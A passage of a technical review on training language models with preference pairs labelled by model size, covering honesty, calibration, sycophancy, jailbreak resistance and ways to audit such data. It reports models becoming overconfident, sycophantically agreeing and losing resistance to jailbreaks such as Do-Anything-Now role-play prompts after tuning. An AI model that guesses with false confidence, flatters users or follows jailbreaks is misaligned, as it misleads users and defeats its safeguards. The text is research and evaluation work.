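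Other kinds of hedging could pass the filter, and the ranking may have favoured confident answers over these hedged ones. When asked whether pasta water needs salt, the assistant in the HHH prompt replies "Honestly, I don't know for sure" and suggests a taste test. In the Faithful prompt, the assistant answers the same question with "Yes" and a numbered list of reasons. The generator with the Faithful prompt always ranked first, so any extra confidence it picked up from these conversations was always in the chosen answer. However, the Faithful prompt also tells the assistant to add caveats when it is unsure, and Kim and colleagues don't report how often each generator hedged.

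They did test the trained models on honesty and truthfulness:

| Model | Honesty test | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 65.6% | 31.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 38.0% |
| Reward model | 78.7% | 54.8% |

Kim and colleagues explain that honesty here is about expressing uncertainty, while TruthfulQA measures how well a model avoids tempting falsehoods. In the version they used, a model picks the true answer to each of 817 questions from a list that includes common misconceptions.

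In the honesty test, a model picks the better of two replies. Askell and colleagues, who wrote the test, say it mixes accuracy with a preference for replies that are humble, point to better sources and avoid giving inaccurate information. They consider it a major weakness that the test doesn't account for what the model knows. "I don't know" is false modesty if the model has the answer. They also found it "a bit ironic" that their models scored best on honesty, since these models made things up in conversation.

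The test is also small. MERA's *ruHHH*, a Russian translation of it, lists 61 honesty items, and the percentages fit that number. The honesty score fell from 40 correct choices to 38, while the TruthfulQA score rose by about 53 questions, far more than chance would explain. The reward model chose correctly on 48 of the 61 honesty items, more than either language model, so it showed no sign of preferring the less honest reply. ALMoST therefore provides good evidence that the model improved on misconceptions, but almost no evidence that it became less honest.

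### Size and false answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested four families of models and found that the larger models of the time did worse on its benchmark. The largest model in one family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model wrote "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest gave the superstition about seven years of bad luck, which a label based on model size would have marked as the better answer.

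Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning what people write, including their mistakes. Two features of the test also worked against large models. It counts "I don't know" and irrelevant truths as truthful, so a model could score well by saying little, and the larger models' answers were more informative. Just over half of the questions also came from a set from which Lin and colleagues had removed those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. That lowered this model's score in particular, though larger models also scored worse in other model families.

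The trend soon weakened. By the end of 2021, Askell and colleagues had found that a prompt with examples of good conduct seemed to make larger models more accurate than smaller ones on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA scores also rise with size among the tuned models that Geng and colleagues used as generators. Qwen 2.5 scores 45.4 with 0.5 billion parameters, 46.5 with 1.5 billion and 57.2 with 3 billion. Llama 3.2 scores 40.0 with 1 billion and 50.6 with 3 billion.

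A size label on these pairs therefore favours the more truthful model, and training on them raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 57.7 with the best Qwen pair. The score also rose to 52.1 with Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B, although those two models are only 1.1 points apart. These gains are the strongest evidence that size labels don't generally make models less truthful. Using GPT-4o to label the same answers raised the score further, to 62.4.

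TruthfulQA says little about whether a model has stopped declining. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They gave the models additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and tasks such as reformatting text, then sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. One of their measures is the share of errors among all replies that aren't correct:

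$$
\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{avoidant}} .
$$

In the example with 1,000 questions, this share is 78% for the larger model. For the smaller one, it is 43% if half of its answers are right.

Zhou and colleagues found that the share rose sharply with scale. Tuned models avoided questions much less often than untuned ones and gave more wrong answers. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models also did not reliably avoid more questions as the questions got harder, when declining would be most useful.

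In a second part of the study, participants judged models' replies and often accepted wrong ones as correct. Human labels would therefore contain some of the same mistakes as size labels, at least when the labelers aren't experts.

The link to current preference data is weaker than these results suggest. Much of the untuned models' avoidance was text that didn't answer the question at all, so less avoidance doesn't necessarily mean less caution. Some tuned models more often gave a lack of knowledge as their reason for not answering, which Zhou and colleagues regard as progress. The study also covered only models from 2023 or earlier and left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning. Developers now mostly take both answers in a pair from tuned models. If neither model declines often, few pairs will compare an answer with "I don't know", and the larger model's tone may matter more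 than its readiness to answer.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues studied how one model picks up another's tone. According to Kim and colleagues, the study found that a larger base model improved knowledge and human preference, but more imitation data did not. Gudibande and colleagues warned that imitation passes on the teacher's style but not its knowledge. They studied SFT, so the warning applies to preference pairs only by analogy. A small model trained on such pairs could learn to sound as sure as the larger generator without the knowledge to justify it.

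### Confidence and calibration

A calibrated model that claims to be 80% sure is right 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big| ,
$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$.

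Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour stated confidence regardless of an answer's quality. They took pairs of answers from a standard test set and added a confidence score out of ten to each answer. When two answers differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the one with the higher score above the other, even if the answer was poor. Giving the worse answer a high score and the better answer a low one made the models choose the worse answer much more often. A DPO-trained model, used as a reward model, had the same bias.

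They also asked four models to rate their own confidence on multiple-choice questions. The two trained only with SFT used a range of scores, while the two trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but their main results are less clear. They compared Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) before and after PPO on six datasets, each with and without written reasoning, and the error fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B, most changes were under two percentage points and went in both directions.

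On GSM8K, Llama3-8B's calibration error fell while the model stayed overconfident. With written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 54.8% before PPO to 73.9% after, and its ECE fell from 43.7% to 25.7%. If its confidence was always too high, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence was about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. ECE fell because the model got more questions right. Its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones at either stage, which a developer tracking only ECE would have missed.

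The DPO loss gives another reason to expect overconfidence. Simplify the 1,000-question example by treating "answer" and "decline" as single outputs. Of the 420 pairs that contrast the two, 360 favour answering, which is six to one. The loss is lowest when

$$
\beta\,[\,s_\theta(\text{answer}) - s_\theta(\text{decline})\,] = \ln 6 ,
$$

so training would ideally multiply the model's odds of answering by $6^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 60 million. SFT on the chosen replies would be best satisfied by answering 90% of the time, exactly as the larger model does. Real DPO runs stop long before they reach the optimum, but they push towards near-certainty where SFT would copy a rate.

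*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this with an experiment on Qwen3-4B. It reports that SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made calibration worse. In every DPO pair, the chosen answer was the one marked correct. In two of the tasks, mathematics and trivia, the rejected answer was an empty string, so every pair in those tasks favoured answering over not answering. Calibration can therefore suffer even when the labels are right, and replacing labels based on model size with accurate ones might not prevent this.

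DPO doesn't have to cause overconfidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds pairs by correcting a model's confidence in individual claims, lowering it for false claims and raising it for true ones. DPO on these pairs improved the match between confidence and correctness. So the effect on confidence depends on the contrast within the pairs as well as on the loss. Ranking answers by model size doesn't include this correction, because nobody checks which claims are true.

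Other recent work treats worse calibration as a common result of tuning after pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier findings that instruction tuning and synthetic data are major causes. It also describes a possible explanation, preference collapse, in which a model concentrates on the preferred answer and ignores others that could be correct.

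Standard benchmarks can hide the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the point that most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. If training turned the smaller model's 400 refusals into guesses and a quarter of them were right, its score would rise by ten percentage points, but it would also give 300 more false answers.

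None of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' main comparison measures calibration, and no published study appears to compare calibration before and after training on size-labelled pairs. The link between size labels and overconfidence is an inference from experiments with other kinds of preference data. It is plausible, but it is not known how large the effect is or whether a judge's labels would do any better.

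The evidence on a related fault, sycophantic agreement, is more direct. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, training on pairs that preferred Qwen 3 32B's answers to Qwen 3 0.6B's produced much more sycophantic agreement than training on the same pairs with the labels swapped, which almost eliminated it. With OLMo 2, preferring the 32B model's answers to the 7B model's produced less sycophantic agreement than the reverse. The larger model isn't always the more sycophantic one, and the trained model seems to learn whichever difference exists between the two generators.

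### Resistance to jailbreaks

Safety can also get worse as models grow. Askell and colleagues found that larger models wrote more toxic text without a special prompt, as measured by an automatic classifier. The HHH prompt reduced toxicity, especially when larger models were continuing toxic text. Whether a larger model is safer can therefore depend on how its developers have prompted or tuned it.

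Geng and colleagues tested the safety of their models on six benchmarks. Three contain unsafe requests that a model should refuse, and the other three contain jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards, for instance by telling it to play a character who follows no rules. The table gives the average score for each group, where higher is safer, and the AlpacaEval 2 score for comparison. The first row shows Tülu-3-8B-SFT before preference tuning.

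| Preference data | Refuses unsafe requests | Resists jailbreaks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 24.9 |
| Tülu 3 original, GPT-4o labels | 95.6 | 79.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 36.1 |

Refusal of plainly unsafe requests hardly changed, but resistance to jailbreaks fell with every dataset, including the judge-labelled one. It fell most with Qwen 3B over 1.5B, the pair with the best benchmark average. That pair's largest drop was on the Do-Anything-Now prompts, from 87.7 to 62.3.

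Geng and colleagues suspect that the Qwen pair taught the wrong lesson because the larger model is the easier one to jailbreak. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.6 on the three jailbreak tests and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 71.1, so the label usually favours the less resistant model. The individual tests partly agree:

| Jailbreak test | Qwen: larger minus smaller | Qwen: change after training | Llama: larger minus smaller | Llama: change after training |
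|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now | −28.7 | −25.4 | +8.0 | −14.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | −14.2 | −13.0 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | +2.4 | −7.8 | +6.6 | −1.5 |

On the first two tests, the larger Qwen model scores lower than the smaller one, and the trained model's score fell by almost exactly that gap. But the larger Llama model is more resistant than the smaller one on all three tests, averaging 80.5 against 74.4, and training on its answers still lowered resistance on all three. The larger Qwen model's lower resistance may explain why the Qwen pair did worst, but it can't be the only reason training lowered resistance.

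Their other suggestion is that the prompts may be the reason. All four datasets used the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data, and if few of those prompts produce answers that differ in safety, a model can learn little about safety from the answer pairs. This would explain why resistance didn't improve, but not why it fell by 15.4 points with one Qwen pair and by only 0.9 with the other.

Across the four datasets, the more a model's AlpacaEval 2 score for following everyday instructions improved, the more resistance to jailbreaks it lost. A jailbreak is an elaborate set of instructions, so a model that has become more likely to follow instructions in general may also be more likely to follow a jailbreak. Four results would fall in this exact order by chance only one time in 24, but four is a small sample, and many other changes that came with the general improvement could explain the pattern.

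If this explanation is right, the loss comes largely from successful preference tuning and only partly from labelling by size. The 4.4-point difference between the best Qwen pair and the original Tülu 3 data can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the datasets also differ in their answers. Geng and colleagues trained a model on the Qwen answers with GPT-4o's labels, but they report no safety scores for it. Running the same six safety tests on that model would show how much of the loss comes from the size labels.

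## Testing and correcting a dataset labelled by an ordering

When an ordering supplies the labels, no one has to read every pair. A developer can put some of the effort saved into checking the dataset, and change the pairs or the training if they find a fault.

### Human labels on a random sample

The most direct check is to draw pairs at random, hide which model wrote which answer, and ask people to choose. Suppose they agree with the label on 62% of 400 pairs. The 95% margin of error is

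$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{400}} \approx 0.048,
$$

so the rate for the whole dataset is probably between 57% and 67%. That is clearly better than a coin flip, but it can't separate a dataset with 60% agreement from one with 65%. Halving the margin takes 1,600 pairs. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per label, 400 labels cost at least $400. At the lawyers' rate in *JudgmentBench*, they would cost about $6,400.

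A good average can hide poor labels in one subject area. If the sample has 100 pairs from each of four areas, the margin of error for each area is about 9.5 percentage points. Having two people read each pair also helps, because 62% agreement with the labels is good if the readers agree with each other 65% of the time but poor if they agree 85% of the time.

People may favour length too, so the developer should record which answer was longer. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 320 of the 400 pairs, and people agree with the label on 66% of those but only 46% of the other 80. The overall rate is still 62%, but readers show no preference for the larger model's answer when it is shorter. The 46% figure has a margin of error of 11 points, so a developer who suspects length should sample both groups equally and reweight the results.

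Even an accurately measured agreement rate doesn't predict how much a model will learn. In the answer-key audit, three reasoning datasets with almost identical label accuracy produced gains ranging from 0.8 to 4.7 points.

### A classifier that sees only style

For the second check, which needs no readers, the developer trains a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by their length and formatting, then tests it on new prompts. Both answers to a prompt must be in the same set, training or test, as Curci and colleagues arranged, or information from one could help classify the other. Their classifier reached an AUROC of 83% on a pair of models whose answers differed little in length, so a check of length alone would have missed the problem.

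The score needs a baseline, such as the same classifier's score on judge-labelled answers to the same prompts. It should also be computed separately for each kind of prompt, because opposite habits on different kinds can cancel out in the total.

A low score applies only to the listed features, and others, such as tone and stated confidence, could still predict the label. A language model given the full text would detect more habits, but it would also detect quality, so its success would not indicate a problem. The test also doesn't show whether a habit is harmful.

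### Training with the labels reversed

To find out whether the direction of the labels matters, the developer can train a second model on the same pairs with chosen and rejected swapped. Let $a_0$ be the score before training, $a_+$ the score with the original labels and $a_-$ the score with the reversed ones. If reversing the labels exactly reverses their effect, the results split into two parts:

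$$
\text{labels} = \frac{a_+ - a_-}{2}, \qquad \text{procedure} = \frac{a_+ + a_-}{2} - a_0 .
$$

Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's. Training on the original labels raised its score from 63.9 to 64.3, and training on the reversed labels lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2. The labels contributed 0.55 points, half the gap between the two trained scores. The procedure itself lowered the score by 0.15 points, the difference between the starting score and the average of the two trained scores.

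Lee and colleagues got a different result with the four correctness datasets they built. Their model scored about 71.1% before training, 73.0% after learning to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and at least 71.9% after learning the reverse. By the same arithmetic, the labels contributed at most 0.55 points and the training procedure at least 1.35. Anyone who compared the trained model only with the untrained one would have attributed the whole gain to the labels.

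The split is accurate only if its assumption holds. In the experiment on bold headings, the number of headings rose from 5.9 to 81.1 with one direction and fell to 1.1 with the other. By the formula, the procedure accounts for 35 extra headings, but training on answers with equal numbers of headings added only 0.2. A third run with randomly assigned labels is therefore a useful control.

Reversing the labels can't separate quality from style. If a benchmark rewards long answers and the larger model writes them, training on the original labels will score higher than training on the reversed ones for that reason alone. The test also requires at least one extra training run, and more if the differences are small enough for the random seed to matter.

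### Testing the two generators separately

The developer can find some faults before any training by running both generators on tests of truthfulness and safety, and by counting how often each declines the same factual questions. On questions that only the smaller model declines, the larger model's accuracy shows whether the labels reward knowledge or guessing.

The table gives safety scores from *Olmo 3* as an example of what to look for. It compares the Instruct models before and after DPO with Qwen 3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in the size-labelled pairs. Higher scores are better in every row.

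| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists Do-Anything-Now prompts | 90.0 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 84.9 | 87.7 |
| Refuses harmful WildJailbreak prompts | 80.9 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 25.7 |
| Answers harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 88.1 | 96.4 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Safe on HarmBench | 87.7 | 94.3 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 77.3 |

On the two WildJailbreak rows, both Olmo models moved towards Qwen's behaviour. They refused fewer harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, but also fewer real jailbreaks. The safety average combines these two rows into one score, which stayed at about 84.5 for the 7B model although each row changed by more than eight points.

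Qwen 3 32B's low refusal score would have been a warning, but not enough for a firm prediction, because the contrast also depends on Qwen 3 0.6B. If the smaller model refuses even less often, the size label favours refusing. HarmBench scores rose although Qwen 3 32B does worse on that test than either Olmo model. The Instruct data also included judge-labelled pairs, so the size labels may not have caused these changes.

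Even when a pair of generators passes this test, training on their answers can make a model worse. The larger Llama 3.2 model resisted jailbreaks better than the smaller one, but training on answers from that pair still weakened the trained model's resistance, so the trained model needs the same tests as the generators.

### Training accuracy against held-out results

During training, the model should order more of the pairs correctly and score higher on questions outside the training data. If its training accuracy rises while those scores stay flat, it may be learning to recognise the generators. Curci and colleagues saw this pattern with single pairs, though a wider quality gap or more consistent labels can also raise training accuracy.

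The held-out questions must be separate from the final tests. Curci and colleagues chose their settings on GSM8K's training questions, the validation part of ARC-Challenge, a science test, and IFBench, which resembles IFEval. With single pairs, the best learning rate was often a tenth of the highest they tried.

One held-out average may not be enough to decide when to stop adding pairs. In *Olmo 3*, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs labelled by model size and then levelled off or fell, while the score on AIME 2024 was still rising. The developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

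The developer can also test the trained model on the human-labelled sample, if that sample was kept out of training. If training makes the model agree more with the size labels but no more with people, the model has learned something other than what people prefer. This check reveals a problem but not its cause, and the developer can do it only after paying for a training run.

### Limiting differences in length

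Before filtering, the judge-labelled and size-labelled pairs in the Olmo 3 Instruct data both had a strong length bias. *Olmo 3* reports that the chosen answer was longer by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the judge-labelled pairs, and by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the size-labelled pairs. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers then kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Unlike ALMoST's length rule, this filter also removes pairs in which the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one.

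The first effects, according to *Olmo 3*, were much shorter answers and lower scores on benchmarks that reward length, particularly AIME and MATH. The developers accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal comparisons.

After reinforcement learning, the model that had been through length control was better than the one that hadn't, and its training was more stable. The developers suspect that this happened with the 7B model because answers were limited to 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can fit more useful reasoning within that limit. A developer who stopped after DPO would see the drop in mathematics performance without this later benefit.

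The limit makes length differences smaller, but the chosen answer can still be the longer one in most pairs. If it is 60 tokens longer in four pairs out of five, those pairs all pass the filter and length still predicts 80% of the labels. Singhal and colleagues corrected this imbalance by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often.

Changing the loss is another option. Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's term by its number of tokens $|y|$:

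$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{s_\theta(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{s_\theta(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]\right).
$$

$\beta$ has to be larger because averages per token are much smaller than sums. Olmo 3 used 5, whereas 0.1 is common for ordinary DPO.

Curci and colleagues used this loss in all their runs, but single pairs still gave poor results. The loss also couldn't have removed formatting habits. They didn't run ordinary DPO for comparison, so the results might have been even worse without normalisation.

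### Adding judge-labelled pairs

*Olmo 3* has the clearest test of combining the two kinds of labels. It trained the same early 7B Instruct model on several datasets and averaged its scores on nine benchmarks. BBH stands for BIG-Bench Hard.

| Preference data | MATH | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 65.5 | 17.9 | 83.2 | 47.7 | 23.8 | 51.9 |
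| GPT-4.1 labels, first version | 72.2 | 14.7 | 80.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1 labels, wider gaps | 72.6 | 19.1 | 82.3 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| Size labels | 79.1 | 22.0 | 78.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| Size labels and GPT-4.1 labels | 80.0 | 21.1 | 83.0 | 66.9 | 49.8 | 60.4 |

Size labels did better than judge labels on MATH and LiveCodeBench but lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points. Adding judged pairs brought IFEval almost back to its starting score and kept the gain in mathematics.

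The mixture's average lead is larger than its lead on most individual benchmarks. BBH accounts for about two thirds of the 2.8-point average lead over size labels. On the other eight benchmarks, the lead averages 1.0 point over size labels and 1.6 over judge labels. The mixture also scores more than 13 points higher on BBH than either source achieved alone, and nobody has explained why. One reason could be a change in how the model formats its final answers, since scoring depends on extracting them from the text.

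A dataset labelled by a judge still needs a capability ordering. To widen the gaps, the developers drew four answers per prompt from a pool of 22 models, with exactly two from a list of seven weaker ones. That raised the average from 55.4 to 56.3, and rejecting the worst answer in each set raised it to 57.4. Using a stronger judge didn't help in early trials, where GPT-5's labels gave worse results than GPT-4.1's.

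### Pooling generators

Drawing answers from more models weakens the link between any one model's habits and the label. Curci and colleagues used nine models in three tiers, with, for example, Gemma 2 27B in the top tier, Mistral 7B in the middle and Qwen2 0.5B at the bottom. Answers from the middle tier counted as chosen when paired with answers from the bottom tier and as rejected when paired with answers from the top.

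If all three pairings of tiers are equally common, the middle tier's rate for a feature cancels out, and the gap between preferred and rejected answers is two thirds of the difference between the top and bottom tiers. If headings appear in 70% of top-tier answers and 20% of bottom-tier ones, they would predict 67% of the labels, down from 75% when only the top and bottom tiers are paired.

The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points. The best single pair is the one that scored highest on those same benchmarks, so its result is somewhat inflated.

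| Trained model | Average single pair | Best single pair | Nine generators | Many models and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models did better with nine generators than with the average single pair. Across all four, pooling closed a little over a quarter of the gap to the judged data.

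The whole improvement came from instruction following. Using nine generators raised the IFEval score by about five points over the average single pair, while scores on the other six benchmarks fell by 0.2 points on average. Curci and colleagues credit the variety of generators, but they had also ranked the nine models partly by IFEval scores. The chosen answers therefore came from models that were better at following instructions, which could explain much of the gain. A version that used seven generators and split them into chosen and rejected sides by size gained only about two fifths as much over the average single pair.

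### Merging adapters

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* keeps the pairs apart during training. Its authors train one adapter for each pair of models and then merge the adapters. An adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding an update $\Delta W_i$, so the simplest merge of $n$ adapters uses their average:

$$
W' = W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta W_i .
$$

Their own method splits each update into $U_i S_i V_i^\top$, where $U_i$ and $V_i$ hold directions and $S_i$ sets how strongly the update acts along them. The same update can be written with its directions rotated in many ways, and averaging directions that don't line up would partly cancel them. The method therefore rotates each adapter's directions to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible, adjusting $S_i$ to keep the update unchanged. It then averages the three parts separately and multiplies the averages.

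| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Average single pair | 75.1 | 52.4 |
| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| One model trained on all pairs together | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Adapters merged by simple averaging | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Adapters merged after rotation | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Longer training doesn't explain the gain on search. The four adapters took 225 training steps in total and the joint run took 227. Training on the best single pair for 236 steps reached only 54.1. Merging after rotation also worked on a second model, Tülu3-8B, where it beat the best single pair by 2.5 points on reasoning and 3.9 on search.

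The quality of the pairs still matters. Merging the two weakest reasoning adapters gave 76.1, less than the best adapter alone. The tests also left out pairs that had already failed, such as the ZeroSearch agents, so they don't show whether merging works when one of the adapters is harmful.

This study and the one by Curci and colleagues reached different conclusions about pooling because they used different baselines. This study found that joint training was worse than a single pair, while Curci's found that more generators helped. Joint training on reasoning scored 74.9, almost the same as the average single pair (75.1) but below the best pair (77.2). Compared with the best single pair, Curci's nine generators gave slightly better results on two models and worse results on the other two.

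A developer who has enough compute for only one training run and doesn't know which pair is best can avoid the risk of picking a bad one by pooling the pairs. If there is enough compute to train on each pair separately, merging the resulting adapters is the better choice on this evidence. The merge takes a few seconds and leaves a single adapter to run.

### Selecting the widest gaps

A developer can also keep only the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, instead of adding generators. Using 5,000 pairs whose answers a judge had rated furthest apart, Lee and colleagues got roughly the same results as with 16,500 pairs. Even 1,000 selected pairs raised scores by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics, 2.3 on harder problems and 0.8 on science and other academic questions.

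The choice of criterion changes which pairs are kept. The top 1,000 pairs by fidelity to the problem and the top 1,000 by lack of padding had only 28% of their pairs in common.

This correction requires a judge, which the ordering was meant to replace. The judge rated each of the 33,000 answers five times, for a total of 165,000 ratings. Labelling every pair directly would have taken 16,500 comparisons. At Lambert's upper figure of a cent per AI label, the ratings would cost about $1,650 and the comparisons $165, though long reasoning traces could cost more to read. In return, each training run uses 70% fewer pairs, which matters mainly if the developer plans many runs.

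A random sample of 5,000 pairs would reduce training just as much and require no reading, so it makes sense to try that first. Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results from a subset of their pairs than from all of them, and they didn't use a judge to choose the subset.
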